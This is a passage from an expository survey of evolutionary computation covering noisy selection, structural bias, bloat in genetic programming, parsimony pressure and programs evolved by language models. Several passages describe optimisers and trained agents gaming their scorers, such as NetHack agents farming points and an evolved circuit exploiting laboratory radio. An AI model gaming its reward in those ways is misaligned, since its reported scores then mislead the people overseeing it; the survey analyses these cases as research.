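The calculation assumes fresh test items in every generation, but most systems reuse the same ones. An instruction that won partly by luck then keeps its lucky score, which later rewrites have to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It might block good changes as well as bad ones. With 16 items, the measured gain of a rewrite that replaced an earlier winner was too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh items predicts 9.7. The smaller error is consistent with lock-in, though their experiments did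 not isolate the cause.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe was meant to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Error on the validation data fell sharply early in the run, which the researchers think came from "climbing randomness". Each probe's training starts from random values, and some of these happen to suit the chosen metric. On test data, the evolved designs improved on the starting one by less than the validation results suggested. The search still closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible performance.

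### Selection for variable scores

Strong selection can favour candidates because their scores are noisy. Suppose that only candidates scoring above 1.5 reproduce, and that scores are normally distributed. A steady robot controller whose scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has to score five standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million evaluations. An erratic controller is worse on average, with a mean of 0.8, but its standard deviation is 1, so it has to score only 0.7 standard deviations above its mean, which happens 24% of the time.

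In this example, the two controllers have equal chances at a cut-off of about 1.02, and any lower cut-off favours the steady one. Under truncation selection, the cut-off depends on how many candidates the algorithm keeps. In a large population made up equally of the two types, keeping the top half gives steady controllers 57% of the places, while keeping the top tenth gives virtually all of them to erratic controllers. Under fitness-proportional selection, only the mean score matters as long as all scores are positive, because a candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score.

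If the erratic behaviour comes from the controller's genotype, its offspring inherit it. Variability then meets both tests for an implicit objective. It spreads even though it lowers the average score, from 0.9 to 0.8 as erratic controllers take over the mixed population. It also stops spreading when the designer removes the supposed cause, that a single lucky evaluation can decide which controllers reproduce. If each score is the average of 100 evaluations, steady controllers get about 91% of the places even when only the top tenth reproduce.

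### What repeated evaluation costs and cures

Averaging *n* independent evaluations divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*n*, so halving the noise takes four times as many evaluations. On a fixed budget, that means testing fewer candidates. The table applies Hu and Tang's formula to a budget of 100 evaluations. Values are in standard deviations of the candidates' true quality. "Real lead" is how much better the winner truly is than the average candidate, and "excess" is how much its score overstates that lead.

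| Candidates | Evaluations each | Real lead, noise = 1 | Excess, noise = 1 | Real lead, noise = 3 | Excess, noise = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.76 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

When noise and true quality vary equally, testing 25 candidates four times each picks almost as good a winner as testing 100 once each, and gives a much more accurate score. When noise varies three times as much as true quality, repeated testing also picks a better winner. When there is very little noise, repeated testing mainly wastes evaluations. For example, if noise varies 0.3 times as much as true quality, going from 100 candidates to 25 would lower the winner's true lead over the average candidate from 2.40 to 1.94 standard deviations.

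*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reduced the noise by training each design from several random starting points in every evaluation. This takes a lot of compute if one evaluation takes hours, as it did in the matrix multiplication search. Re-evaluating only the final winner takes much less compute and gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, but it happens too late to change which candidate won.

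Repeating an evaluation on the same test questions averages out only the randomness in the candidate's answers. The candidate may still score well because the test happens to contain questions that suit it, and correcting for that requires new questions. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

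A more accurate score does not always produce a better result. In Hu and Tang's experiments, larger selection sets led to larger held-out gains on a question-classification task but not on a set of math word problems. They also tested drawing new items every generation, in one setting with three runs, and this did not increase the final gain.

Repeating an evaluation does not correct a score that measures something other than the wanted quality. The sorting program that always returns an empty list would pass the same tests every time.

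### Is an exploit an implicit objective?

Lehman and colleagues compare evolved exploits to obeying the letter of the law while ignoring its spirit. On this view, an exploit results from optimising the explicit objective exactly as written. Dharna and colleagues take a similar view of agents trained on the dungeon game NetHack, many of which stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of trying to finish the game. They say the agents were simply maximising the feedback they received.

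The test of whether a trait spreads even though it lowers the score supports this view. The program that scheduled three transactions spread because its score was high, and selection would no longer favour it if incomplete schedules scored zero. Erratic controllers, by contrast, can spread despite a lower average score than their rivals.

The opposing view starts from what the designer wrote and meant. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. The fitness function rewarded any output, closeness to 25,000 cycles per second, and steadiness over a two-millisecond sample. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, so it was not an oscillator. The fitness function contained no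 term for radio reception, and reading it would not have revealed that the result depended on what else was in the room. On this view, radio reception was an implicit objective of the whole process, which included the laboratory.

The two sides disagree about what counts as the fitness function. All these exploits follow it exactly if it is the scorer as it actually runs, together with everything that affects its output, but some do not if it is the rule the designer meant the scorer to apply. Feldt's rule was to keep mechanical stress low, and the evolved brakes increased the force enormously. Correct arithmetic would have given them a very poor score, so under the second interpretation this exploit fits the definition of an implicit objective. The empty list does not fit it under either interpretation, because an empty list really is sorted.

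The scorer as it runs is a better guide than the designer's rule to what a population will do, because selection depends on the number the scorer returns. The designer's rule is more useful for deciding what to repair. Feldt's rule could stay the same once the arithmetic was fixed, but the sorting tests needed another rule, such as requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

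## Preferences for parts of the search space that fitness does not explain

Even with a perfect fitness function, an optimiser may search some regions better than others. The steps that generate offspring can steer a population towards certain regions, such as the centre or the edges of the allowed range, regardless of the fitness of solutions there. Researchers call this structural bias. It matters because designers rarely know where the best solution lies, and an optimiser that seldom visits a region is likely to miss good solutions in it.

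In *Structural bias in population-based algorithms*, Kononova, Corne and colleagues (2018) compare a biased optimiser to a tilted pinball machine. The player still moves the ball, but it keeps rolling towards the lower side. On an ordinary problem, the bias is hard to see because the population is also moving towards better scores.

### Searching through noise

To separate the two movements, Kononova and colleagues use a fitness function that ignores the candidate and returns a new random number between 0 and 1 at every evaluation. They run the optimiser on it many times, record the best point from each run, and test whether these points are spread uniformly over the search space.

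A short proof explains why they should be. Suppose an optimiser with no preferences evaluates *N* points, *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ, each equally likely to lie anywhere. The scores have nothing to do with the positions, so each point has a 1/*N* chance of being the best. For any region *A*, therefore:

P(best point in *A*) = (1/*N*) × [P(*Z*₁ in *A*) + … + P(*Z*ₙ in *A*)] = P(*Z*₁ in *A*)

This is just the share of the search space that *A* occupies, so the best points of many runs should cover the space evenly.

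The proof assumes that positions do not depend on scores, but a real optimiser uses earlier scores to place later points. The proof therefore does not establish uniformity for real optimisers. Uniformity is still a reasonable standard of comparison, because earlier scores contain no information about where the next low or high score will occur.

Kononova and colleagues tried this on a standard genetic algorithm whose candidates were lists of 30 numbers between 0 and 1. The algorithm chose each parent by a tournament of two and produced one child at a time by crossover and a small mutation. The child replaced the worst member of the population if it scored at least as well. They also tested particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate is drawn towards the best point it has visited and the best point any candidate has visited. They ran each algorithm 50 times at each of three population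 sizes, with 300,000 evaluations per run.

| Algorithm | Population | Where the final best points lay |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 5 | Nearly uniform |
| Genetic algorithm | 20 | Somewhat closer to the centre |
| Genetic algorithm | 100 | Clearly gathered around the centre |
| Particle swarm | 5 | Around the corners, with few in the middle |
| Particle swarm | 20 | Nearly uniform |
| Particle swarm | 100 | Towards one corner and away from the opposite one |

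The best points of the starting populations were close to uniformly distributed in every case, so the patterns arose during the runs. Kononova and colleagues compared the output of their random number generator with numbers derived from atmospheric noise and saw no important difference, so a faulty generator is an unlikely cause.

### How crossover contracts a population

The genetic algorithm's crossover accounts for at least part of the pull. For each of the 30 numbers, it places the child at

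*c* = *p*₁ + *a*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the parents' values and *a* is a random number drawn uniformly between −*d* and 1 + *d*. If *a* is 0 the child copies the first parent, if it is 1 the child copies the second, and if it is ½ the child lands halfway between them. The setting *d* controls how far beyond its parents a child can land.

Suppose the parents are independent draws from a population with mean *m* and variance *V*. Subtracting the mean from both sides gives

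*c* − *m* = (1 − *a*)(*p*₁ − *m*) + *a*(*p*₂ − *m*)

Because the parents are independent, the variance of the children is *V* times the average of (1 − *a*)² + *a*². The number *a* has a mean of ½ and a variance of (1 + 2*d*)²/12, so *a*² averages ¼ + (1 + 2*d*)²/12. By symmetry (1 − *a*)² has the same average, and so:

**variance of children = *V* × [½ + (1 + 2*d*)²/6]**

Kononova and colleagues used *d* = 0.25, a common choice, which makes the multiplier 0.875. If children replaced their parents every generation, crossover alone would remove about half of the variance in five generations. The multiplier reaches 1 only when (1 + 2*d*)² = 3, or *d* ≈ 0.366. On the noise function, scores are unrelated to position, so this contraction comes entirely from variation bias.

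Mutation eventually stops the contraction by adding variance. If each mutation adds a variance of σ², the variance *V* of a large population settles where *V* = 0.875*V* + σ², which gives *V* = 8σ². If the mutation's standard deviation is 1% of the range, the population's standard deviation would be about 2.8% of the range, compared with 29% for uniformly spread points.

Populations cluster around their own average, which need not be the centre of the space. How close the average is to the centre probably depends on population size. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, the average of 100 uniformly random starting points is typically within about 0.03 of the centre in each dimension, whereas the average of five is typically off by about 0.13. Chance also moves a small population's average further during the run. Large populations would therefore consistently contract near the centre, while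 small ones would contract in a different place each time.

Kononova and colleagues also suggest that a larger population has more chances to form a dense cluster, whose members then produce further offspring nearby. Such clusters could form anywhere, so this would not explain a pull to the centre in particular. They also prove a theorem about a simplified algorithm with random parents and random replacement, and take it to predict stronger bias in larger populations. But in that theorem the break-even value of *d* for a population of *N* is (√((3*N* + 9)/(*N* − 1)) − 1)/2, which is 0.72 for a population of five and 0.38 for a population of 100, so small populations contract over a wider range of settings.

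### Candidates that leave the allowed range

Crossover and mutation can also produce values outside the allowed range, so the algorithm needs a rule to handle them. If the range is 0 to 1 and a child has a value of 1.07, a saturation rule changes it to 1, and a wrap-around rule changes it to 0.07. A penalty rule leaves the value alone but gives the child a worse score than any valid candidate.

Saturation piles candidates up on the boundary. If a parent has a value of 0.98 and the mutation has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 34% of its offspring will land at exactly 1, the upper bound. More candidates need repair as the number of dimensions grows. If each coordinate independently has a 4.5% chance of falling outside the range, 75% of candidates need repair in 30 dimensions and 99% in 100 dimensions.

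Caraffini, Kononova and Corne (2019), in *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution*, tested all three rules. Differential evolution makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two members of the population to another member, then mixing the result with an existing candidate. They ran eight versions of it on the noise function with each rule and with populations of 5, 20 and 100. Only one version, which moves each candidate part of the way towards the best one found so far, was clearly biased. Its final points gathered near the centre under saturation and wrap-around. The penalty rule removed this bias, as did a different crossover operator that copied fewer values at a time. However, neither the original crossover nor the move towards the best candidate produced a clear bias in other combinations. Population size made little difference.

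Structural bias therefore cannot be predicted by checking each operator separately. The penalty rule doesn't always remove it. Caraffini and colleagues also tried the rule on a genetic algorithm with a population of 100, and a weak bias remained, as one would expect if crossover contracts the population even when every child stays inside the range. They may also have underestimated the bias in differential evolution, because they chose settings that produced few out-of-range candidates and judged the plots by eye.

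### The BIAS toolbox and larger surveys

Judging plots by eye is slow and can miss mild biases. *BIAS* (Vermetten, van Stein and colleagues, 2021) automates the job with a free software package. The user supplies the final best points from repeated runs in which fitness is pure noise, and the package applies 39 statistical tests to them. Of these, 36 examine one coordinate at a time, which makes 1,080 tests in 30 dimensions. At a 1% significance level, points drawn uniformly at random would fail about 11 of those 1,080 by chance, so the results need a correction for the number of tests.

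The toolbox needs many tests because points can depart from uniformity in many ways. They may gather at the centre or the boundaries, form clusters, leave gaps, or take only certain evenly spaced values. When Vermetten and colleagues ran the tests on artificial samples with known biases, no single test was best at detecting every type of bias. A machine-learning classifier predicts the type of bias from the test results. Fifty runs of an optimiser are usually enough to detect a strong bias, while 600 runs detect more of the mild ones. Among 432 existing algorithms, the toolbox mostly detected bias towards the centre and points restricted to certain values.

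A successor, *Deep-BIAS* (van Stein, Caraffini and colleagues, 2023), replaces the tests with a neural network trained on artificial samples. The network missed fewer biased samples than the original but raised slightly more false alarms. Its main weakness was that it often overlooked saturation, in which several points lie exactly on a boundary. Statistical tests detect this easily because uniformly random points have essentially no chance of landing there. *Deep-BIAS* recommends using the original toolbox to decide whether an algorithm is biased and the network to judge the type and strength of the bias.

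Caraffini, Wang and Bäck found bias even in methods that keep one solution at a time rather than a population, though their visual and statistical tests did not always agree.

Structural bias also occurs in optimisers that handle two objectives at once. These optimisers return a set of compromises, candidates that no other beats on both objectives. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (Kudela, Bäck and van Stein, 2026) tested 120 of them on 11 random problems, in 2 and 10 dimensions, with 100 runs of 30,000 evaluations each. The objective values were unrelated to position, but the number of compromises among 10,000 random points ranged from about 10 to all 10,000, depending on the problem.

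Many algorithms showed little bias. Many of the others placed too many points near the boundaries, and this bias varied more in strength than the pull to the centre. One algorithm placed about three times as many points in the outermost parts of the range as a uniform spread would. The excess grew when more candidates counted as compromises. Kudela and colleagues suspect saturation, the software's default repair rule, but did not rerun the algorithms with a different rule to check.

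They tested only one software package, PlatEMO, mostly with its default settings, so their results may not hold for other implementations of the same algorithms. They also warn that noise may be an unfair test of methods that adapt as they go. Suppose a method takes smaller steps when improvements become rare. On noise, the hundredth evaluation has only a 1% chance of beating the previous 99, so the steps would shrink and the search would stall wherever it happened to be. The same method might move differently on a problem where better solutions lie near good ones.

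An even spread across runs is also weak evidence that each run searches widely. The final candidates of NNIA, one of the 120 algorithms, were spread almost uniformly when its runs were pooled, but were tightly clustered within a run.

### When the bias changes results

On a problem with one strong peak, the scores can outweigh a structural bias. Kononova and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm on a standard set of test functions and found that those with a single peak, or nearly so, were the least sensitive to the bias. On one function with many peaks, populations of 5, 20 and 100 reached similar scores but in different places. The final points covered the whole range with a population of five, but none lay in the outer regions with a population of 100. Population size affects more than structural bias, so this comparison cannot isolate the bias's effect. But the pattern matches the one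 on noise, and someone who looked only at scores would miss it. This matters when an engineer wants to find all the parameter values that fit some data about equally well.

Bias can also distort comparisons between algorithms. Many classic test functions have their best point at the centre of the range, so an algorithm that drifts there does well regardless of how well it searches. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) recommends test sets that shift the best point elsewhere, and notes that many researchers choose which functions to test their own methods on.

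Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, found that Harris hawks optimisation, a swarm method popular in building design, ranked first of 11 solvers on the original functions with 30 variables. After Ambrosini shifted and rotated the functions, it ranked last. On one of them, Rastrigin's function, its median result rose from 10.5 to 339 (lower is better), while the other solvers scored between 170 and 286. It also came last or second to last on all three versions of a building-performance problem. Rotation can hurt an algorithm for reasons unrelated to the centre, so the fall does not measure centre bias alone.

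*The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023) describes a test for centre bias that changes only the position of a function's best point. The test divides an algorithm's result on each shifted function by its result on the original. The ratio should be near 1 for an algorithm without centre bias. A geometric mean of the ratios above 10 counts as confirmation of the bias, though such a high threshold can miss milder cases.

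Better performance on a central optimum is weaker evidence of a bias towards the centre. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) examined variants of CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a normal distribution and keeps adjusting that distribution. Every group of variants did best when the optimum was at the centre, whichever type of structural bias it had. The variants biased towards the boundaries sometimes got stuck even when the optimum was on a boundary. A central optimum may be easier to reach because it is at most half the range away from any starting point in each dimension, while a corner can be the full range away in every dimension.

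Closeness to the centre could be an implicit objective, but these experiments are only partial evidence for it. The Harris hawks results suggest that a method can keep favouring the centre even when this worsens its scores, but Ambrosini did not remove the suspected cause. Caraffini and colleagues removed the centre bias from one version of differential evolution by changing its repair rule, but they tested it on noise, where staying near the centre does not worsen the scores. Running that version with both repair rules on a function whose best point is far from the centre would combine the two tests.

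## Programs that grow without getting better

In genetic programming, where candidates are programs of varying length, populations often drift towards longer programs. Researchers noticed in the early 1990s that average program size would stay roughly level for some generations and then climb quickly, while scores hardly improved. They call this bloat, which Riccardo Poli and colleagues defined as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness" (quoted in Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019, *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*). Not all growth is bloat, because most runs start from small random programs, which may need to grow before they can handle every test case.

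Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. The formula *x* + 2*y* has five nodes, with the plus sign at the top, *x* on one branch, and a multiplication sign with 2 and *y* below it on the other. A subtree is any node and everything beneath it, and crossover swaps a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree of the other. An evolved program might instead read *x* + 2*y* + 0 × (*x* − *y*), which has 11 nodes but gives the same output, because the part in brackets is multiplied by 0 and is therefore inert code.

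Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas to fit five real datasets, with 100 programs per population, 100 generations and no limit on tree depth. Average error fell sharply in the first few generations and more slowly afterwards. Average size fell at first, as selection removed poor programs from the random starting population, then rose quickly. Banzhaf and Bakurov also made a simplified copy of each tree by replacing subtrees with smaller ones that gave the same outputs on the training data. These copies were two to three times smaller than the originals. They also grew, but much more slowly, so inert code accounted for most but not all of the growth.

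Growth can also speed up. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon reports that program size rose roughly as the number of generations to the power 1.2 to 1.5 over the first 50 generations. Langdon predicted that the power would eventually reach 2, so that doubling the length of a run would quadruple program size. In runs of up to 600 generations, this happened on continuous problems, but on discrete ones the population converged and growth slowed.

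### Five explanations

Inert code may spread by hitchhiking on useful code, because crossover often copies neighbouring pieces together. Stronger selection should then make programs grow faster, because the programs that carry both kinds of code multiply faster.

Inert code may also protect a program's active code from crossover. Suppose two programs each have 20 active nodes, every offspring undergoes one crossover at a random node, and any change to active code ruins it. A program with 20 inert nodes passes on its active code intact half the time, while one with 180 inert nodes does so 90% of the time. If the longer program scores 9 and the shorter one 10, fitness-proportional selection still gives the longer one more working offspring, in the ratio 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 to 10 × 0.5 = 5. Length would then act as an implicit objective, spreading even though the longer program scores lower. If this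 explanation is right, more destructive variation should make programs grow faster.

According to the removal bias explanation, programs grow because inert code tends to lie low in the tree, in small subtrees. Crossover can replace an inert subtree with one of any size without harm, because the replacement will be inert too. If crossover removes three inert nodes and inserts nine, the offspring keeps its parent's score and is six nodes longer. Removing a large subtree is more likely to destroy active code. This source of growth should disappear if crossover swaps only subtrees of equal size.

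Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, offer an explanation for this growth that does not depend on crossover. When improvements become rare, the search mostly finds new programs with the same score as the old ones, and far more of these are long than short. For example, two two-input functions and two variables can form 86,016 trees of 11 nodes and 1,081,344 trees of 13 nodes. For many kinds of program, the fraction with any particular behaviour is roughly constant beyond a certain length, so the number with a given score rises about as steeply as the total. Langdon and Poli therefore expect programs to grow in any unbiased search that uses a fixed scorer and allows program length to vary.

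The crossover bias explanation, which Dignum and Poli proposed in 2007, is that programs grow because selection discards the tiny programs that crossover produces. Subtree crossover doesn't change the average size, but it spreads sizes out and produces many tiny programs. For example, it might turn four programs of 20 nodes into programs of 1, 9, 25 and 45 nodes, which still average 20. If a single node cannot solve any of the task, selection discards that program and the average rises to 26.3. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, Dignum and Poli showed that bloat is worse if crossover has already spread out the sizes before selection begins.

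### Testing the explanations

Tackett (1994), in *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, varied the selection pressure. As Banzhaf and Bakurov summarise the results, average growth was proportional to that pressure, and there was no bloat when the algorithm ignored fitness. Langdon and Poli made a similar comparison on a standard problem in which programs steer a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. They also found that fitness-based selection caused the growth.

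These results rule out the simplest account, that crossover itself lengthens programs. In Price equation terms, the growth came from selection, not variation bias. The results do not show which of the five explanations is right, because all five depend on selection.

The evidence for protection as an explanation of bloat is mixed. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) tested it in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* and found it incomplete. They attributed bloat mainly to the way fitness is distributed among possible programs, which supports the argument from the number of long programs. Banzhaf and Bakurov expected more bloat from a high crossover rate but found that trees grew larger when they used mostly mutation. They conclude that their mutation operator, which replaces a random subtree with a new random one, was more destructive than crossover and that protective code grew as a result.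 This fits the protection explanation, but replacing small subtrees with larger ones could also lengthen programs directly. Running the same mutation without selection would show how much of the growth came from protection.

Very long runs suggest that bloat can stop. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, crossover was no longer disruptive once programs reached about a million nodes. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) continued some runs for up to 100,000 generations on the six-input multiplexer, a small logic problem in which two input bits choose which of the other four to output. Some programs exceeded 100 million nodes, but there were signs of a limit. For tens or hundreds of generations at a time, every program in the population behaved identically. Selection then had no differences in score to act on, and Tackett's result implies that growth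 should stop under those conditions.

Researchers have not agreed on one explanation, but the explanations are compatible. Inert code could hitchhike at first, later protect the programs that contain it, and be common throughout because so many possible programs are long.

### The size evolution equation

Poli derived an equation that any explanation has to satisfy. If *p*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the probability of selecting a program of size *ℓ* in generation *t*, the expected mean size in the next generation is

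**E[*μ*(*t* + 1)] = Σ *ℓ* × *p*(*ℓ*, *t*)**

where the sum runs over all sizes. Subtracting the current mean gives the expected change:

**E[*μ*(*t* + 1) − *μ*(*t*)] = Σ *ℓ* × [*p*(*ℓ*, *t*) − *Φ*(*ℓ*, *t*)]**

where *Φ*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the fraction of current programs that have size *ℓ*. Crossover doesn't appear in either equation. They hold for symmetric subtree crossover, meaning that it treats the two parents alike, so whatever one offspring gains the other loses on average. This is the Price equation with a transmission term of zero.

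In the earlier example of four programs with sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and scores 1, 2, 2 and 3, fitness-proportional selection raised the expected mean size from 25 to 28.75. The equation gives the same growth no matter how crossover rearranges the code.

Removal bias is consistent with this. The offspring that keep their parents' score are longer on average than their parents, but the same crossovers must also produce shorter offspring, many of which lose some score. Mean length rises only when the next round of selection removes these lower-scoring offspring. A designer who uses symmetric crossover can therefore stop bloat by changing how likely programs of each size are to reproduce.

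### Keeping programs short

The oldest remedy is a hard limit on program size or depth. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) attributes to John Koza a version in which the algorithm discards any offspring that exceeds the limit and keeps a copy of a parent instead. This favours parents close to the limit, because their offspring often exceed it, so the population fills with programs just under the limit. Giving oversized offspring a score of zero, or trying the crossover again, avoids this.

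A depth limit also controls size, but only loosely. A binary tree with 17 levels can have from 33 to 131,071 nodes. Depth limits tend to produce bushy trees, while size limits tend to produce thin ones. A common rule is to estimate the size of the smallest program that could solve the problem and allow 50% to 200% more, but that estimate may be hard to make.

**Parsimony pressure** instead subtracts a penalty for length:

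adjusted score = score − *c* × size

| Size | Score | Adjusted, *c* = 0.02 | Adjusted, *c* = 0.06 | Adjusted, *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 40 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | −1 |

With *c* = 0.02, the longest program still has the best adjusted score, and the expected mean size rises to 28.3. With *c* = 0.1, the program that solves the task best ties for the worst adjusted score. A penalty this heavy can fill a population with tiny programs that do nothing useful. Soule and Foster (1998) found that parsimony pressure often worsened average results because some populations failed outright, even though others succeeded.

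If the length penalty is too light, programs keep growing even after their unadjusted scores have levelled off. Length then spreads even though each extra node lowers the adjusted score. Growth also stops when selection stops, so length can pass both tests for an implicit objective.

Poli and McPhee replace guesswork with a formula. The covariance between size and adjusted score is Cov(size, score) − *c* × Var(size), which is zero when

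***c* = Cov(size, score) / Var(size)**

In the example, *c* = 7.5 / 125 = 0.06. The adjusted scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 add up to 2, so fitness-proportional selection gives an expected mean size of (10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.6) / 2 = 25, the same as the current mean. The algorithm has to recalculate *c* every generation because the covariance and the variance both change. The actual mean still drifts a little because the selection of parents involves chance.

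Holding size steady slows progress here. The whole population has a mean score of 2, and the selected parents have an expected mean of 2.25 without the penalty and 2.1 with it. Some of the lost gain may have come from useful code. When longer programs score worse, *c* is negative and the method rewards length, so it prevents shrinkage as well as growth.

The designer can also choose how fast the mean should change. For a rise of *D* nodes per generation, setting the expected change equal to *D* gives

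*c* = [Cov(size, score) − *D* × mean score] / [Var(size) − *D* × mean size]

For *D* = 1 in the example, *c* is (7.5 − 2) / (125 − 25) = 0.055, and the expected mean size is 26. Poli and McPhee made average size grow in some phases of a run and shrink in others.

**The Tarpeian method** gives the worst possible score to a random share *P* of the programs that are longer than average. It does this before evaluating them, which saves computing time. With *P* = ½, each of the two longer programs in the example has an even chance of scoring zero. Averaging over the four equally likely outcomes gives an expected mean size of 23.9, down from 28.75. The method also rejects the best program half the time without running it. Dabhi and Chaudhary warn that it becomes too aggressive when *P* is large.

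Naik and Dabhi (2013), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, compared the Tarpeian method with three others on six formula-fitting problems, using 40 runs of 50 generations. On one problem, the Tarpeian method with *P* = 0.5 produced trees of about 25 nodes, while double tournaments, which choose by score and then by size, produced trees of at least 36. But the Tarpeian method scored only 0.022, compared with at least 0.083 for double tournaments, where higher is better. On another problem, raising *P* from 0 to 0.5 increased tree size from 17.3 to 19.4 nodes. The results table gives identical Tarpeian figures for two problems, probably because of a copying error, so the comparison is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods.

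**Lexicographic parsimony pressure** uses size only to break ties in score. In tournaments between two of the four programs, the 20-node and 30-node programs both score 2, so it would favour the smaller one. This lowers the expected mean size only from 32.5 to 31.7, because longer programs still win on score. Exact ties are also rare when scores are continuous. Bucketing helps by treating programs with similar scores as tied, but it ignores real improvements that are too small to move a program into a different bucket.

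Pareto methods treat score and size as separate objectives. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The 20-node program dominates the 30-node program, but none of the other three is dominated, so the population keeps a range of compromises. As a side effect, a tiny, useless program survives as long as nothing equally small scores higher.

Dabhi and Chaudhary report that deleting inert code during the run can cause premature convergence. They also cite evidence that bloat and overfitting are independent, so a shorter program will not necessarily do better on new data.

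### Programs written by language models

The guarantee that variation leaves average program size unchanged does not hold when a language model produces the variants. A model asked to improve a program may add more code than it removes, so programs could grow through biased variation as well as selection.

In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found growth that closely resembles classical bloat. They used language models to evolve selection rules for a separate genetic programming system that fits formulas to data. Each rule's score was its average fit on four datasets, with 1 being a perfect fit. The table gives medians for the best rules after 20 generations. "Advice" means the prompt described what makes a good selection rule.

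| Model | Advice | Lines, no size control | Lines, size control | Score, no size control | Score, size control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 80 | 43 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 222 | 41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 124 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 211 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Programs were two to six times as long without size control and scored no better. Each setting had three runs, but the figures of 222 lines and 0.75 come from a setting where only one run finished within 24 hours.

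Zhang and colleagues controlled program size in two ways. The prompt set a limit of 30 lines, which the models sometimes exceeded. The algorithm penalised a program for every rival that scored at least as well and was the same length or shorter. The penalty was larger when the two programs had similar code. Turning off size control changed the whole survival rule, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

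Longer code sometimes helps. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) tracked programs that language models evolved for three kinds of task. Code size rose steadily in one family of methods, especially with GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to score better on general numerical optimisation and on packing items into bins, but worse on finding short routes between cities. With another method, Evolution of Heuristics, code for the route task kept growing, but this growth was closer to bloat because no measured feature of the code was strongly related to its score.

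The best programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical runs got longer, but this is weaker evidence of bloat because they measured the best program found so far. That program changes only when the score improves, so any growth came with a better score. The search as a whole was less efficient than the length of the best programs suggests, because about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that earlier edits had deleted.

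Prompts can also steer program size directly. The *LLaMEA-SAGE* system (2026) prompts the language model to raise or lower a chosen feature of the code. Such instructions change the variation step, whereas parsimony pressure changes selection. An experimenter could test which step causes the growth by repeating Tackett's control with a language model, which would rewrite parents chosen at random rather than by score for many generations. If the programs still grew, variation bias would be at least part of the cause.

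## Selection for robustness to mutation

Inert code can protect a program because a mutation that lands in it does no harm. A candidate can also resist mutations without being longer. Two neural networks of the same size may score equally well, yet a small random change to the weights ruins one network's score and hardly affects the other's. The second network has higher mutational robustness. Fitness functions normally score each candidate without mutating it first, so they don't reward robustness directly. Populations can still become more robust, because the mutated offspring of fragile candidates tend to score poorly.

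### Counting grandchildren

In a hypothetical population, a fast type of candidate leaves 2 offspring on average and a slow type leaves 1.5. Each offspring carries a mutation with probability *u*. Of these mutations, 20% are harmless in the fast type and 80% are harmless in the slow type. The rest are lethal, so offspring that carry them do not reproduce. Here is what happens to 100 parents of each type when *u* is 0.8.

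| | Fast type | Slow type |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 100 | 100 |
| Offspring | 200 | 150 |
| Offspring able to reproduce | 72 | 126 |
| Grandchildren | 144 | 189 |

The slow type starts as half of the population and makes up 43% of the offspring but 57% of the grandchildren, so anyone who counted only offspring would think the fast type was winning. A candidate's robustness affects how many of its offspring reproduce, but not how many offspring it has, so its effect appears only when we follow a lineage for at least two generations.

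In each generation, the number of fast candidates able to reproduce is multiplied by 2(1 − 0.8*u*), and the number of slow ones by 1.5(1 − 0.2*u*). The two are equal when

2 − 1.6*u* = 1.5 − 0.3*u*, which gives *u* = 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.385

The fast type takes over below this mutation probability and the slow type above it. Just above the threshold, the slow type's advantage takes longer to appear. At *u* = 0.5, the multipliers are 1.2 for the fast type and 1.35 for the slow type, and the slow type doesn't have more births until the fourth generation.

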